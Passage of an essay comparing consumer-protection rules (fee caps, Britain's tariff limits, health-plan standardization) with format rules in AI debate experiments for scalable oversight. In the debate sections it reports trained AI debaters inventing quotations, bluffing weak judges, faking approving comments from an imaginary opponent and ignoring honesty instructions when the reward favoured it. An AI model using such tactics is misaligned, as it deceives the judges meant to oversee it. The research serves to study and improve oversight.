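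Mukharlyamov and Sarin conclude that price limits help when they stop firms from profiting from customers' inattention, and that the usual scepticism is justified otherwise. The level of profit also matters. Before the CARD Act, banks earned 7.9% of balances on borrowers with credit scores below 620, compared with 1.6% on all cardholders, so they could absorb some loss. A debater trained only to win has no equivalent of spare profit, so if a length limit blocks one winning tactic, training will favour any other that the rules allow.

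### American caps in 2026

In 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule that would have cut late fees at large card issuers to $8. Banks sued, and in April 2025 a federal court struck the rule down after the CFPB, under new leadership, had stopped defending it. In May 2025 Congress repealed a CFPB limit on overdraft fees. Johnson (2026) argued in June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the $8 limit would have raised the cost of cards for the 74% of customers who pay their bills on time.

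Customers who paid on time would have been worse off only if issuers had recovered the lost fee revenue from them. After the CARD Act, cardholders with higher credit scores saw no clear rise in interest or other fees, which counts against Johnson's prediction. However, an $8 limit would have been far tighter than the 2010 limit, and issuers might have responded more strongly.

In January 2026 President Trump called for a one-year cap of 10% on credit card interest rates, which would need an act of Congress to bind lenders. This differs from a cap on fees because the interest rate is the card price that borrowers notice most, so s is high and the formula predicts that lenders would try to recover nearly all of the lost revenue. They might also stop lending to some people. In the two years before the CARD Act's fee limits, borrowers with scores below 620 paid interest of about 20.6%, and a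 10% cap would have cost banks more than their profit on those accounts. Banks were already losing money on borrowers with scores from 660 to 719, who paid about 15.2%. Those years included a severe recession, and card lending has been more profitable since, but a cap that low would probably still leave many riskier borrowers without a card.

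## Limits on how many products are sold and how they are designed

A disclosure rule requires an electricity supplier with a complicated tariff to print its prices in a set table, while product standardization may require the supplier to redesign the tariff or withdraw it.

Like a fee cap, a ban on a confusing product can protect people who read nothing, because the product is no longer on sale. But a ban requires more of the regulator than a disclosure form does, because the regulator has to judge that few people would be better off with the product, not just know which facts matter to buyers.

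### Britain's four-tariff limit

Britain had opened household gas and electricity to competition by 1999, and six large companies came to supply nearly every home. In November 2010 the energy regulator, Ofgem, announced a review of the market. According to Oxera's *Consumer decision-making in complex markets*, Ofgem estimated that suppliers' margin on a typical customer buying both fuels had risen by 38% in three months, to £90. In *Supply companies failing consumers*, a press release on the findings, Ofgem said competition was being stifled by complex tariffs, poor conduct by suppliers and a lack of transparency. Ofgem reasoned that people who cannot compare tariffs stop shopping around, which lets suppliers charge them more.

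One of the tariffs that Ofgem wanted to ban had no standing charge, the fixed amount that most households pay however much energy they use. SSE (2013), one of the six large suppliers, said it recovered its fixed costs on this tariff by charging more for the first block of units. For example, a supplier might charge 24p for each of the first 700 kilowatt-hours in a year and 14p for the rest. The extra 10p on the first block adds £70, so a household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours pays £490, the same as it would with a £70 standing charge and a flat price of 14p. Customers told SSE that the two prices were confusing, and SSE supported the ban.

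Ofgem's first plan, in 2011, was stricter than the rules it eventually adopted. Each supplier would have had one standard tariff for each payment method. Ofgem would have set the fixed part itself, so that suppliers competed on a single unit price. This would have imposed by law the common format that Gaudeul and Sugden describe, in which a household can see at once which of two tariffs is cheaper. Ofgem dropped the plan in October 2012 after objections and proposed looser rules, which came into force around the end of 2013:

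- A supplier could offer at most four tariffs for gas and four for electricity.
- Each tariff had one unit price and one standing charge, which could be zero.
- Suppliers could offer only a few kinds of discount, and had to state them in pounds.
- Nearly every tariff had to be open to new and existing customers alike.

In *The Retail Market Review* (2013), the regulator Ofgem said it aimed to remove "unnecessary complexity" while leaving room for innovations that customers value. The limit on tariffs had some popular support. MoneySavingExpert (2013), a consumer website, reported that 83% of people in its 2011 poll would prefer fewer tariffs even if prices rose. But people who vote in such polls are not typical households, and someone can want fewer tariffs overall and still want to keep their own.

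### Littlechild's critique

Stephen Littlechild, who had run the electricity regulator before Ofgem replaced it, was one of the strongest critics of the 2011 plan. He compared it to the bed of Procrustes, the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed. He argued that a uniform standing charge would eliminate tariffs with no standing charge, which many customers liked, and would hinder the more flexible prices that smart meters would make possible. He also doubted that the market needed such a remedy. People who shopped around saved 10% to 15%, as they always had, so even customers who never looked paid fairly close to the best price available.

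Littlechild later argued that Ofgem's own customer research did not support its claim that complexity kept people from switching. By 2013, switching had fallen to less than half its 2008 level. But in 2009 Ofgem had restricted suppliers from charging less in other companies' home regions than in their own, which reduced what a household could save by switching. Suppliers had also stopped selling door to door. If people had stopped switching because there was less to gain, simpler tariffs would not bring them back. Economists at the University of East Anglia warned that the new rules might reduce the possible savings further and weaken competition.

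### What the tariff rules did

Suppliers generally kept their most popular and profitable tariffs. The large companies soon each offered one standard tariff, whose price they could change, and two or three with fixed prices. They withdrew most of their green tariffs. E.ON withdrew StayWarm, which let customers over 60 pay a fixed monthly bill however much energy they used that month. SSE had to withdraw a tariff that comparison websites had rated the best on the market, because its discount was larger in the first year than in the second.

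The ban on two-price tariffs hurt people who used little energy. In the example above, a holiday cottage that uses 200 kilowatt-hours a year would pay £48 on the two-price tariff and £98 with the standing charge. A supplier could set the standing charge at zero, but it would have to recover the £70 through a single price of about 16.3p per kilowatt-hour. A household using 6,000 kilowatt-hours would pay £980, or £70 more than on a tariff with a standing charge, and would probably leave. The supplier would be left with light users who did not cover its fixed costs. Suppliers therefore withdrew tariffs with no standing charge, even though the rules allowed the charge to be zero.

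Ofgem referred the whole market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2014. The CMA's *Energy market investigation* (2016) concluded that the four-tariff limit, the ban on complex tariffs and the restrictions on discounts harmed competition. The CMA saw few if any signs that customers were shopping around more or finding tariffs less complicated, and people who had ignored the market before the rules still ignored it.

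The CMA also doubted that the limit could ever reduce the number of tariffs enough for households to compare them unaided. By 2016, 34 companies sold both gas and electricity to households. With four tariffs each, they could offer 136, so anyone looking for the cheapest would still need a comparison website. Yet the rules made those websites less useful by preventing them from negotiating exclusive cheap tariffs with suppliers or giving customers part of their commission as a discount.

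The CMA did not estimate what the tariff rules had cost customers, and much of its concern was that the rules might prevent future innovations. It had only about two years of experience with the rules and no comparable market without them. Its finding of no clear rise in shopping around is more damaging, because the rules were meant to increase it.

The CMA agreed with Littlechild about the rules but did not share his favourable view of the market. It estimated that customers of the six large companies overpaid by about £1.4 billion a year between 2012 and 2015. Those who bought both fuels on a standard tariff and paid on receipt of a bill could have saved 23% on average by changing supplier, tariff and payment method. Ofgem may have been right that many customers were paying too much but chosen a remedy that did not help them.

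### From rules to a principle

The CMA published its proposed remedies in March 2016, and Ofgem acted before the final report. On 14 April, it told suppliers in a letter, *CMA provisional remedies* (2016), that it would generally stop enforcing the rules in question immediately. Suppliers could again offer complex tariffs, more than four tariffs, and bundles or reward points that the rules had banned. Ofgem kept its restrictions on fixed-term contracts and on "dead" tariffs, which are closed to new customers. It confirmed the changes that September in *Modification of electricity and gas supply licences* (2016), and they took formal effect on 28 November.

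After Ofgem dropped the limits, its disclosure rules still required suppliers to give customers a tariff information label and a comparison rate, both designed for simple tariffs. Ofgem had to ask suppliers to adapt them until it could replace them. A comparison figure often depends on product standardization that isn't obvious, because a single formula suits only products with roughly the same structure.

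The CMA proposed replacing the limits with a principle that suppliers should consider "the ease with which customers can compare value for money" when designing tariffs. It argued that detailed rules can never cover every case and encourage companies to look for gaps. However, the principle as worded covered only comparisons among a supplier's own tariffs, so a company could satisfy it with a clear range of tariffs that were still hard to compare with a competitor's.

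Ofgem then extended the approach to sales and marketing. New Power's *Ofgem consults on changes to tariff options* reports that the regulator had removed about 30 pages of tariff rules and proposed five short principles, including one requiring tariffs to be clear and easy to understand. Unlike a list of banned features, a principle can cover a tariff that nobody has invented yet. But a supplier cannot check its compliance by counting its tariffs, and the regulator has to judge each doubtful case.

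In its September decision, Ofgem admitted that people who never switched might pay more if suppliers could again reserve cheap tariffs for new customers. The CMA expected that suppliers would also compete to keep existing customers, and that this would outweigh the effect. Parliament did not want to rely on that, and in 2018 it required Ofgem to cap the price of standard tariffs. By contrast, Littlechild has since suggested that the government could remove all of Ofgem's powers over the retail market, but the government's review of the regulator largely ignored such calls, according to Faversham House's *What does the Ofgem Review mean for retail?* (2026).

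### Seven insurance designs in Massachusetts

Massachusetts's 2006 health reform set up an exchange, a regulated marketplace where people without insurance from an employer could buy their own. In *How Product Standardization Affects Choice*, Ericson and Starc (2013) studied the part that served people whose incomes were too high for subsidies. Insurers there had wide freedom to design their plans, and by late 2009 six of them offered 25 plans.

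The plans differed in several ways. A deductible is the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts paying. After that, the patient may owe a fixed sum for each treatment, called a copayment, or a percentage of the bill, called coinsurance. A $500 copayment for a hospital stay costs the patient less than 20% coinsurance if the bill is above $2,500 and more if it is below, but few people know in advance what their bill will be.

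In 2010 the exchange replaced the insurers' own designs with seven standard ones: one gold, three silver and three bronze. Gold covered the largest share of medical costs. Within each design, deductibles and other payments were the same at every insurer. Insurers could still set their own premiums, and they competed on brand and on their networks of doctors and hospitals. The exchange also changed its website, which had listed plans in order of price, so that customers picked a design first and then an insurer.

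Ericson and Starc compared people who enrolled in the two months before the change with those who enrolled in the two months after it.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose a plan with a high deductible | 54% | 29% |
| Average share of medical costs covered by the chosen plan | 78% | 83% |
| Chose Neighborhood Health Plan | 38.7% | 49.3% |
| Chose Fallon | 21.1% | 7.6% |

The two groups were of similar age, and nothing comparable had happened in the same months a year earlier. Customers could expect to pay about $259 a year less in deductibles and other charges because they bought more generous cover.

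Neighborhood gained mainly because the plans on sale changed. Insurers had to fill the gaps in their ranges, and Neighborhood now offered a cheap bronze plan with a low deductible. In a simulation where customers weighed plan features as they had before, the new range of plans gave Neighborhood 72% of the market. But customers also began to give much more weight to whether a plan was bronze, silver or gold, which limited Neighborhood's share and accounts for most of the move away from bronze.

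However, customers did not become clearly more sensitive to price. One estimate showed a rise of about 4%, which could easily be chance, and another showed a slight fall. This fits poorly with the theory that standard products let people concentrate on price. In Massachusetts, people who no longer had to compare every insurer's deductibles seem to have thought more about how much cover they wanted and, if anything, slightly less about which insurer to choose.

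The working paper also finds that insurers captured part of the benefit by changing their premiums. Plans of the same generosity became slightly more expensive, if anything, and premiums rose most for less generous plans. Ericson and Starc estimate that the average customer still gained the equivalent of $23 to $26 a month, or 6% to 7% of premiums, and would have gained more if insurers had not changed their prices. This estimate treats the choices people made after the change as evidence of what they wanted. Using their earlier choices instead also gives a gain, but of a different size. Neither method can show whether people were right to buy more cover, because the study had no data on their medical bills. Insurers were also still learning how customers would respond, so their first prices may not have lasted.

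Ericson and Starc ran an online experiment with hypothetical purchases to separate the effect of the new menu from that of the new website. Moving from the old menu and website to the new ones cut the share of people who chose a high deductible by 16 percentage points, compared with 25 points in the real market. Other participants saw the new menu in the old list format. They were more likely to choose either a gold plan or one with a high deductible, perhaps because people tend to choose from one end of a long list. Standardization therefore worked partly through a better display, which the exchange could build only because the designs were standard.

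Massachusetts reduced the number of plan designs, but the number of plans on sale rose because most insurers offered more of the designs than before. Ericson and Starc calculate that a stricter rule, allowing only one bronze, one silver and one gold design, would have left customers worse off at 2010 prices. A single bronze design could not have served both the customers who wanted a high deductible and those who did not.

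### Why a shorter menu can help

In *When Less Is More* (2023), Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber studied how the number of health insurance plans offered to school employees in Oregon affected their choices. Employees lost less money through poor choices when their district offered fewer plans. Abaluck and Gruber attributed this to the quality of the plans rather than to long menus overwhelming employees. Larger menus contained worse options on average, and employees did not avoid the worse ones well enough to make up for it.

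Suppose a district offers four plans that would cost a typical employee $3,000, $3,200, $3,400 and $4,400 a year in premiums and medical bills. If employees choose more or less at random, they pay $3,500 on average. Removing the $4,400 plan lowers the average to $3,200, even though employees are not choosing more carefully. If the district removes the $3,000 plan instead, the average rises to about $3,670.

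A shorter list of products helps consumers only if whoever shortens it removes the bad options. An employer can compare health plans using its own staff's medical costs, and has some reason to want staff to choose well. Ofgem limited the number of tariffs but let suppliers decide which to withdraw, and suppliers had no reason to withdraw their most profitable ones first. In Massachusetts, the insurance exchange chose the designs itself and modelled them on plans insurers already sold, which made it less likely to remove something customers valued.

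### Identical products at different prices

Insurers in Massachusetts still differed in their networks, so customers might have had good reasons to pay more for one than another. Medigap policies are a cleaner test. Older Americans buy them to cover costs that Medicare, the public insurance programme, leaves to the patient. In most states, federal rules sort the policies into lettered types, and every policy with the same letter provides the same basic benefits.

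In *Price Variation in Markets with Homogeneous Goods* (2009), Nicole Maestas, Mathis Schroeder and Dana Goldman found that insurers still charged very different premiums for the same type of Medigap policy, and attributed the differences to the effort of searching for a cheaper one. Ericson and Starc cite earlier work by Starc showing that Medigap customers also prefer some brands to others even though the benefits are identical. Customers may trust a familiar company more or expect better service from it, so some of the price difference may pay for something they value.

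Standardization probably made Medigap easier to understand. Ericson and Starc cite interviews in which programme administrators reported less confusion among customers, but consider this evidence only suggestive because many other rules changed at the same time. They also cite Amy Finkelstein's finding that minimum standards for Medigap policies reduced the share of people who had one. Apparently, some people who wanted less coverage than the standards required went without a policy.

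The British energy market is similar, since a household gets the same gas and electricity whichever supplier it uses. The CMA found that customers who bought both fuels from the large suppliers could have saved an average of £164 a year between 2012 and mid-2015. For those on standard tariffs who did not use prepayment meters, the possible saving reached about £330 in the spring of 2015, when the four-tariff limit had been in force for more than a year. The limit may not have caused the increase, because falling wholesale prices probably reached the cheapest tariffs first. But simpler tariffs did not make prices converge. About 70% of the large suppliers' customers were on standard tariffs, and many of them had not switched for years. A common format helps people who compare offers, which most of these customers were not doing.

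### The repeal of America's standardized plans

The US federal government also adopted standard plans for the health insurance marketplace it runs in states without their own. In 2023, it began requiring insurers to offer plans with standard deductibles and other patient charges (Pollitz, Lo and Wallace, *Standardized Plans in the Health Care Marketplace*, 2023). The marketplace labelled these plans "easy pricing", and customers who looked only at them could concentrate on premiums and networks.

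This was closer to the compulsory basic product in Heidhues and colleagues' model than to the British limit, because insurers could still sell their own designs. At first it did little to reduce the number of plans, and the average customer in 2023 could choose from more than 100. The government then began to limit the other designs too. Eventually, Fierce Healthcare reports, an insurer could offer only two non-standard designs at each metal level, such as bronze or silver.

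The Trump administration repealed both the requirement and the limit in May 2026, starting with plans for 2027. CMS, the agency in charge of the marketplace, argued in its fact sheet *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026) that the repeal would reduce the burden on insurers and the government, allow more innovation in plan design and give people more choice. Insurers may drop their standard plans, keep them as they are, or keep them with different charges. The marketplace will also stop displaying standard plans differently from the rest. The Massachusetts experiment suggests this may matter, because people chose differently from the same menu when they saw it as a plain list.

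The CMA had made a similar argument about innovation in Britain, but only after finding that the tariff rules had failed to get customers more involved. CMS's fact sheet gives no evidence that standard plans had failed to help people compare. In March, before the rule was final, the consumer group Families USA (2026) objected that shoppers in many areas already faced dozens of plans, and sometimes more than 100, with different deductibles and other charges. The Medicare Rights Center, which helps people choose cover, also opposed the change. Many of the states that run their own marketplaces have standard plans and can keep them.

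Other critics expect insurers to exploit the new freedom. In 2025 KFF, a health research organization, warned about a separate change that allows plans at the same metal level to differ more in how much they cover. Customers might not notice if an insurer sold a plan that covers less than the standard one, and the lower coverage will be harder to spot where there is no standard plan to compare it with. *No Standards, No Limits*, from the newsletter evensun, reports that the government has also stopped requiring an insurer's plans to differ meaningfully, and warns that insurers could fill the list with nearly identical silver plans.

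The limit on non-standard designs had included an exception for plans aimed at people with chronic or expensive conditions. Suppose one plan charges people with diabetes less for insulin. Most customers would find this a complication, but for someone with diabetes it could be the best plan available. A rule that removes confusing products will also remove some useful ones, just as a debate rule that allowed only stable arguments would exclude some sound ones. Exceptions can reduce this loss, but to grant one, the regulator has to recognize that a product is useful before anyone has been able to buy it.

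## Debate rules on quotations, length, turns and templates

Most of the format rules that researchers have tried in AI debates restrict how debaters present their arguments rather than which arguments they may use. In this way, they resemble disclosure boxes more than bans on confusing products. Each rule covers something that a program or a judge can check easily, such as whether a quotation is accurate, and leaves the rest of the argument for the opponent to attack.

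### Verified quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The debate software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Together, the two debaters could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

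Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time in debate and 74% of the time in consultancy, where the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the debaters belonged to a university debating team. When GPT-4 replaced them, judges were no more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with AI debaters and automated the quotation check. A program searched the story for an exact match to each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech.

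| Help given to the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied the quotation rule while keeping everything else about the debate the same. AI judges did worst when debaters could use only their own words, best when they could use only quotations, and in between when they could use both. The debater defending the wrong answer evidently gained more from paraphrasing. This is some of the clearest evidence that a format rule can help a judge, but it doesn't separate the value of the quotations from the value of checking them, because no group used unchecked quotations.

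The check confirms that the words appear in the story, but the debater still chooses which words to quote. Suppose the question is whether a sailor trusts the captain, and a debater quotes the sailor saying "I never trusted him". The program would mark the quotation as verified even if the sailor was lying to a spy, and only the opponent could supply that context.

Khan and colleagues found that 67% of human judges' errors were partly due to the debater with the right answer choosing poor quotations. In 26% of the errors, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation. AI judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

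Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task. Three used an article that only the debaters could read and a similar quotation check. In the others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges also did better with a debate than when answering alone without the article, but no better than judges who could read it. On the other tasks, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than alone.

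Much of the earlier experiments' success may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge text that the experimenters had hidden. Later researchers have mostly given the judge the whole problem, and some have trained the debaters instead of only prompting them. A quotation check would still be useful in these debates. In the debate-training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic facing a weakened judge learned to invent quotations from the solution it was attacking. An exact-match test would catch invented quotations but not false paraphrases.

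### Word limits

AI judges tend to prefer longer arguments even when they are worse. Khan and colleagues asked debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per speech and found that those who wrote more won more often. For the main experiment, they asked for 100 words and rejected any speech shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They gave consultants twice as many words per speech as debaters, so that the judge would read roughly the same amount in consultancy as in debate.

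When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning, they enforced the word limit by reducing a critic's reward in proportion to the number of excess words. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar peak accuracy. The exact limit apparently mattered much less than having one at all, which stopped the critic from winning by sheer length. However, the runs without a limit were only preliminary, and each limit had only one main training run.

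A short critique can be enough when the error is in one place. In one problem, the solver had to minimize an expression of three positive numbers. It found a candidate minimum by assuming that a cubic equation would have three positive roots there. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real root at that point, so the solver's answer was impossible. The judge rejected the solution. A critic would have more trouble explaining an error that emerges only from several steps combined.

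A length limit that helps AI judges may not suit people. In a survey during Khan and colleagues' pilot experiments, nine of the 16 human judges who replied said longer arguments were easier to judge, and most of the others saw no difference. These judges read attentively for pay, so they may have tolerated more text than a busy overseer would.

### How people have adapted to limits on length

American policy debate limits speaking time but not the number of words. Two teams of two students argue over a proposed government policy. In high schools, each student typically has eight minutes to build a case and five minutes for a rebuttal. Judges commonly treat an unanswered argument as conceded, so a team can win by making more points than its opponents have time to address.

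Many debaters therefore learned to speak at 300 words a minute or more, about twice the speed of conversation. An eight-minute speech contains 1,200 words at 150 words a minute and 2,800 at 350. Judges needed practice to follow such speeches, and outsiders found the activity hard to understand. In 2002 the main national association for school debating introduced another format, Public Forum, for judges without specialist training. Very fast speech is less useful in this format because the judge may not be able to follow it.

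A word limit stops debaters from gaining an advantage by speaking faster, but they can still gain one by making many short claims. A 150-word critique can hold ten objections of 15 words each. If each takes 40 words to answer, the other debater needs 400 words and has only 150. Judges could remove much of the incentive to do this by refusing to treat unanswered points as conceded, or by requiring the critic to name one decisive error. Kenton and colleagues included the second requirement in the critic's prompt but did not test its effect separately.

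US federal appeals courts had a similar problem with written arguments. Until 1998, the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure generally limited a party's main brief to 50 pages. Word processors let lawyers fit more on each page by choosing a compact typeface or tightening the spacing. The committee that revised the rules concluded that this had made the page limit almost meaningless. Rule 32 has since let lawyers file a longer brief only if they certify that it stays within a limit on words or, for typewriter-style typefaces, lines. The word limit was 14,000 at first, and a 2016 amendment cut it to 13,000. Footnotes and quotations count towards the total.

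This stopped lawyers from gaining space through typography, but gave them a reason to compress the text. Some replaced phrases with acronyms, which saved words but made their briefs harder to read. In 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dismissed an appeal by the company Pi-Net after its lawyers had brought a brief under the limit partly by deleting the spaces between words. A human judge notices that immediately, but an automatic word counter may count the joined words as one. An AI debater trained against a word counter would have the same incentive to invent abbreviations or run words together.

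### Turn order and the number of turns

In a debate with alternating turns, the last speaker can make a claim that nobody has a chance to answer. Khan and colleagues avoided this within each round by having both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the speeches from earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues did the same because earlier work found that alternating turns could bias the judge towards the second speaker. They also made a copy of every debate with the two sides' speeches in the opposite order. This balances any advantage from the order across the experiment, but a person reading one copy may still favour whoever comes first.

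Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write. To keep this delay from revealing who was dishonest, they showed the judge neither speech until both were ready. Judges could decide when to end a debate and lost a few points for each extra round. A third of their mistakes came after they had stopped too soon, either after one round or just after changing their minds. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to prevent such early stopping.

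More rounds of debate do not necessarily make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that their strongest AI judge did about equally well however many there were, while weaker judges became less accurate after two. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also found that the number of turns had little effect.

Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of rebuttals more directly. In their debates about computer code and logic puzzles, one model proposed a solution and another, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge did about as well when the researchers removed the later speeches and left only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from that opening statement.

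By contrast, a rebuttal did help in one of the debate-training experiments by Kenton and colleagues. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge told right answers from wrong ones more reliably, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, an extra turn made no difference.

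These results are compatible. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win, so the critics had less reason to bluff and the proposer had fewer bluffs to expose. A rebuttal may justify the extra turn mainly when training has made the critic deceptive and the judge cannot check the critic's claims alone. Even then, the solver used part of its extra turn to write in capital letters and make accusations against the critic.

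*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested turn rules in 100 matched runs in which small models forecast inflation together. One version reordered the speakers between rounds and silenced the one that an AI judge ranked lowest. The forecasts converged more than when every model spoke in both rounds. The experiment isolates the combined effect of these rules, but it measures agreement, not accuracy, and silencing a model whose forecast differs from the others could increase agreement even if that forecast is right.

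### Staged speeches and a ban on new evidence

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed template, inspired by Public Forum and similar formats. Two AI debaters received the same detective story and argued to a human judge who had not read it. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect.

Each side gave three speeches. In the first, it described the case using facts that helped its argument, without accusing anyone. In the second, it made its accusation and explained the evidence. In the third, it answered the other side and could reinterpret evidence already presented but not introduce new evidence. Throughout the debate, neither side could invent facts or use information from outside the story.

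A ban on new evidence in the last speech prevents a debater from raising a fact too late for the opponent to respond. It also prevents an honest debater from using a decisive fact that becomes relevant only after the opponent has presented their case. The ban does not stop a debater from emphasizing minor facts, repeating a weak point or using impressive language. Liu and colleagues tested whether such tactics influenced the judges.

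The 68 debates covered four stories, each with one plain debate and 16 altered versions of it. In each altered version, one side used one of four styles. There were two versions for each combination of style and side.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift in verdicts towards that side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Moved earlier information to a different place in the argument to influence first impressions | 9.2 points |
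| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as presenting only two options when there were more | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added no substance | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length and added another supporting reason | 11.1 points |

The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate and received a bonus for identifying the culprit. Taken together, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise have won half the verdicts would win about 59% by using one of the styles.

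No single style had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues planned for only 80 judges per style, so the individual estimates are imprecise, and the results don't show that any style worked better than another. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret, because a judge persuaded by an extra reason may be responding to its content and not just to the length of the speech.

Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the altered side and none changed it the other way. They rewrote each debate that failed this test until it passed. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of jargon, fallacies and padding that had already influenced an AI judge, and average examples might have much less effect. But training also selects for arguments that work on the judge, so debaters trained to win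 might find more effective versions than the ones tested.

The styles probably also looked more powerful than they would be in a real debate, because the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the style. The opponent was still answering the plain version, so it could not point out a new fallacy or translate the jargon. About 30% of the judges of altered debates correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not identify it. An opponent who exposed the tactic might have reduced its effect, although the judges who noticed it may just have been more careful readers.

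Speaking order made a larger difference than any of the styles. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about six times in ten. But Liu and colleagues kept the same speaking order in every version of a story. The side with the right answer spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect easier mysteries in the first pair. Carro and colleagues had worried about the opposite effect, an advantage for the second speaker. Until someone reverses the order within the same stories, a designer cannot safely assume that either position is an advantage.

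Among the judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, people who already knew how to approach a mystery may have been both more likely to look for physical evidence and better at judging. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, giving judges a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the answers to objections. This would regulate the judge instead of the debater, and it might reduce the effect of several styles at once.

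Every debate in this study followed the same stages and the same ban on new evidence. The results show that persuasive styles can still influence verdicts under these rules. The study had no comparison group without the rules, so it can't show whether they helped. American card issuers also had room to persuade, in the letters that accompanied their disclosure boxes.

### Rules on citations and templates for arguments

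In mathematics, a debater can make a false solution look authoritative by citing a theorem that the judge doesn't know. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem, paper or competition answer without a full proof. The solver could use standard undergraduate results without proof, and the judge decided which results counted as standard.

The rule prevents the solver from replacing a proof with an invented reference, but it requires a weak judge to recognize which results are advanced. A solver could describe a false claim as well known, or supply a proof too complicated for the judge to check. The rule could also lengthen a correct solution, since the solver would have to prove a theorem that a mathematician would cite.

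Kenton and colleagues gave this instruction to the judge both with and without a critic, so the advantage of debate in their study does not show whether the citation rule helped. Without a critic, the solver also developed a trick that the rule did not cover. It added comments that imitated the judge or an opponent and approved its own work. The share of its solutions with such comments rose to about 90% early in training, and later almost all had them. In one case, the solver added remarks to a wrong answer from an imaginary opponent who found no flaws, and the real judge accepted the solution. A ban on writing in someone else's voice would be easy to state, but a program might not reliably distinguish a fake endorsement from a legitimate summary of an objection.

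A rule in a debater's instructions may have little effect if the reward favours breaking it. In one version, the critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them. By the end of training it rarely conceded, and it behaved much like a critic instructed only to make the strongest case against the solution. The word limit worked better because the critic lost reward for exceeding it.

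Kenton and colleagues also tried a template that required the solver to write numbered steps, each within a character limit. They hoped that a weak judge would find short steps easier to check. With the template, the solver's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without it. They suggest that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics, but they did not examine the solutions closely enough to confirm this.

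This comparison isolates the template's effect reasonably well, because both versions had the same kind of judge and no critic. But the lack of a critic also limits how far the result applies to debate. Numbered steps could be more useful when an opponent can say "step 7 is false" and the judge can look only at that step. Protocols that split an argument into subclaims depend on this kind of targeted challenge.

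Carro and colleagues used another kind of template, which fixed a debater's broader position. For example, a debater claiming that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research into supersonic aircraft had to stay consistent with the false view that such aircraft never existed. Without this rule, the two debaters might have ended up making the same factual claim in different words. Barnes and Christiano had required explicit claims for a similar reason.

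The requirement may also have made the false side easier to refute, because that side had to defend a sweeping falsehood instead of a narrow one. Carro and colleagues applied it to every debate, along with the same word limit and number of turns, so the improvement in human judgment is evidence for the whole format, not for any one rule. The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues did isolate one rule, which required the liar to commit to a single answer.

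### Whether debaters may choose or change sides

Many early experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also let one debater choose its answer and gave the opponent the other one. Compared with a consultancy where a single AI chose its own answer, the judge was more likely to notice when the debater chose wrongly, but did slightly worse when it chose correctly. The opponent was therefore most useful when the debater was wrong, which is also when a trainer most needs the judge to withhold a reward.

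Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and let both models change sides. They used 620 difficult questions on which two strong models initially disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the premise or step that divided them, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave a final answer. Its accuracy averaged 62.1%, compared with 49.2% after debates in which neither side could change its answer.

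The weaker model did very little judging, however. The stronger models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in the cases the researchers checked, it almost always accepted the agreed answer. Before any discussion, the better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions on average, so someone who knew which model was better could have matched that accuracy by trusting it.

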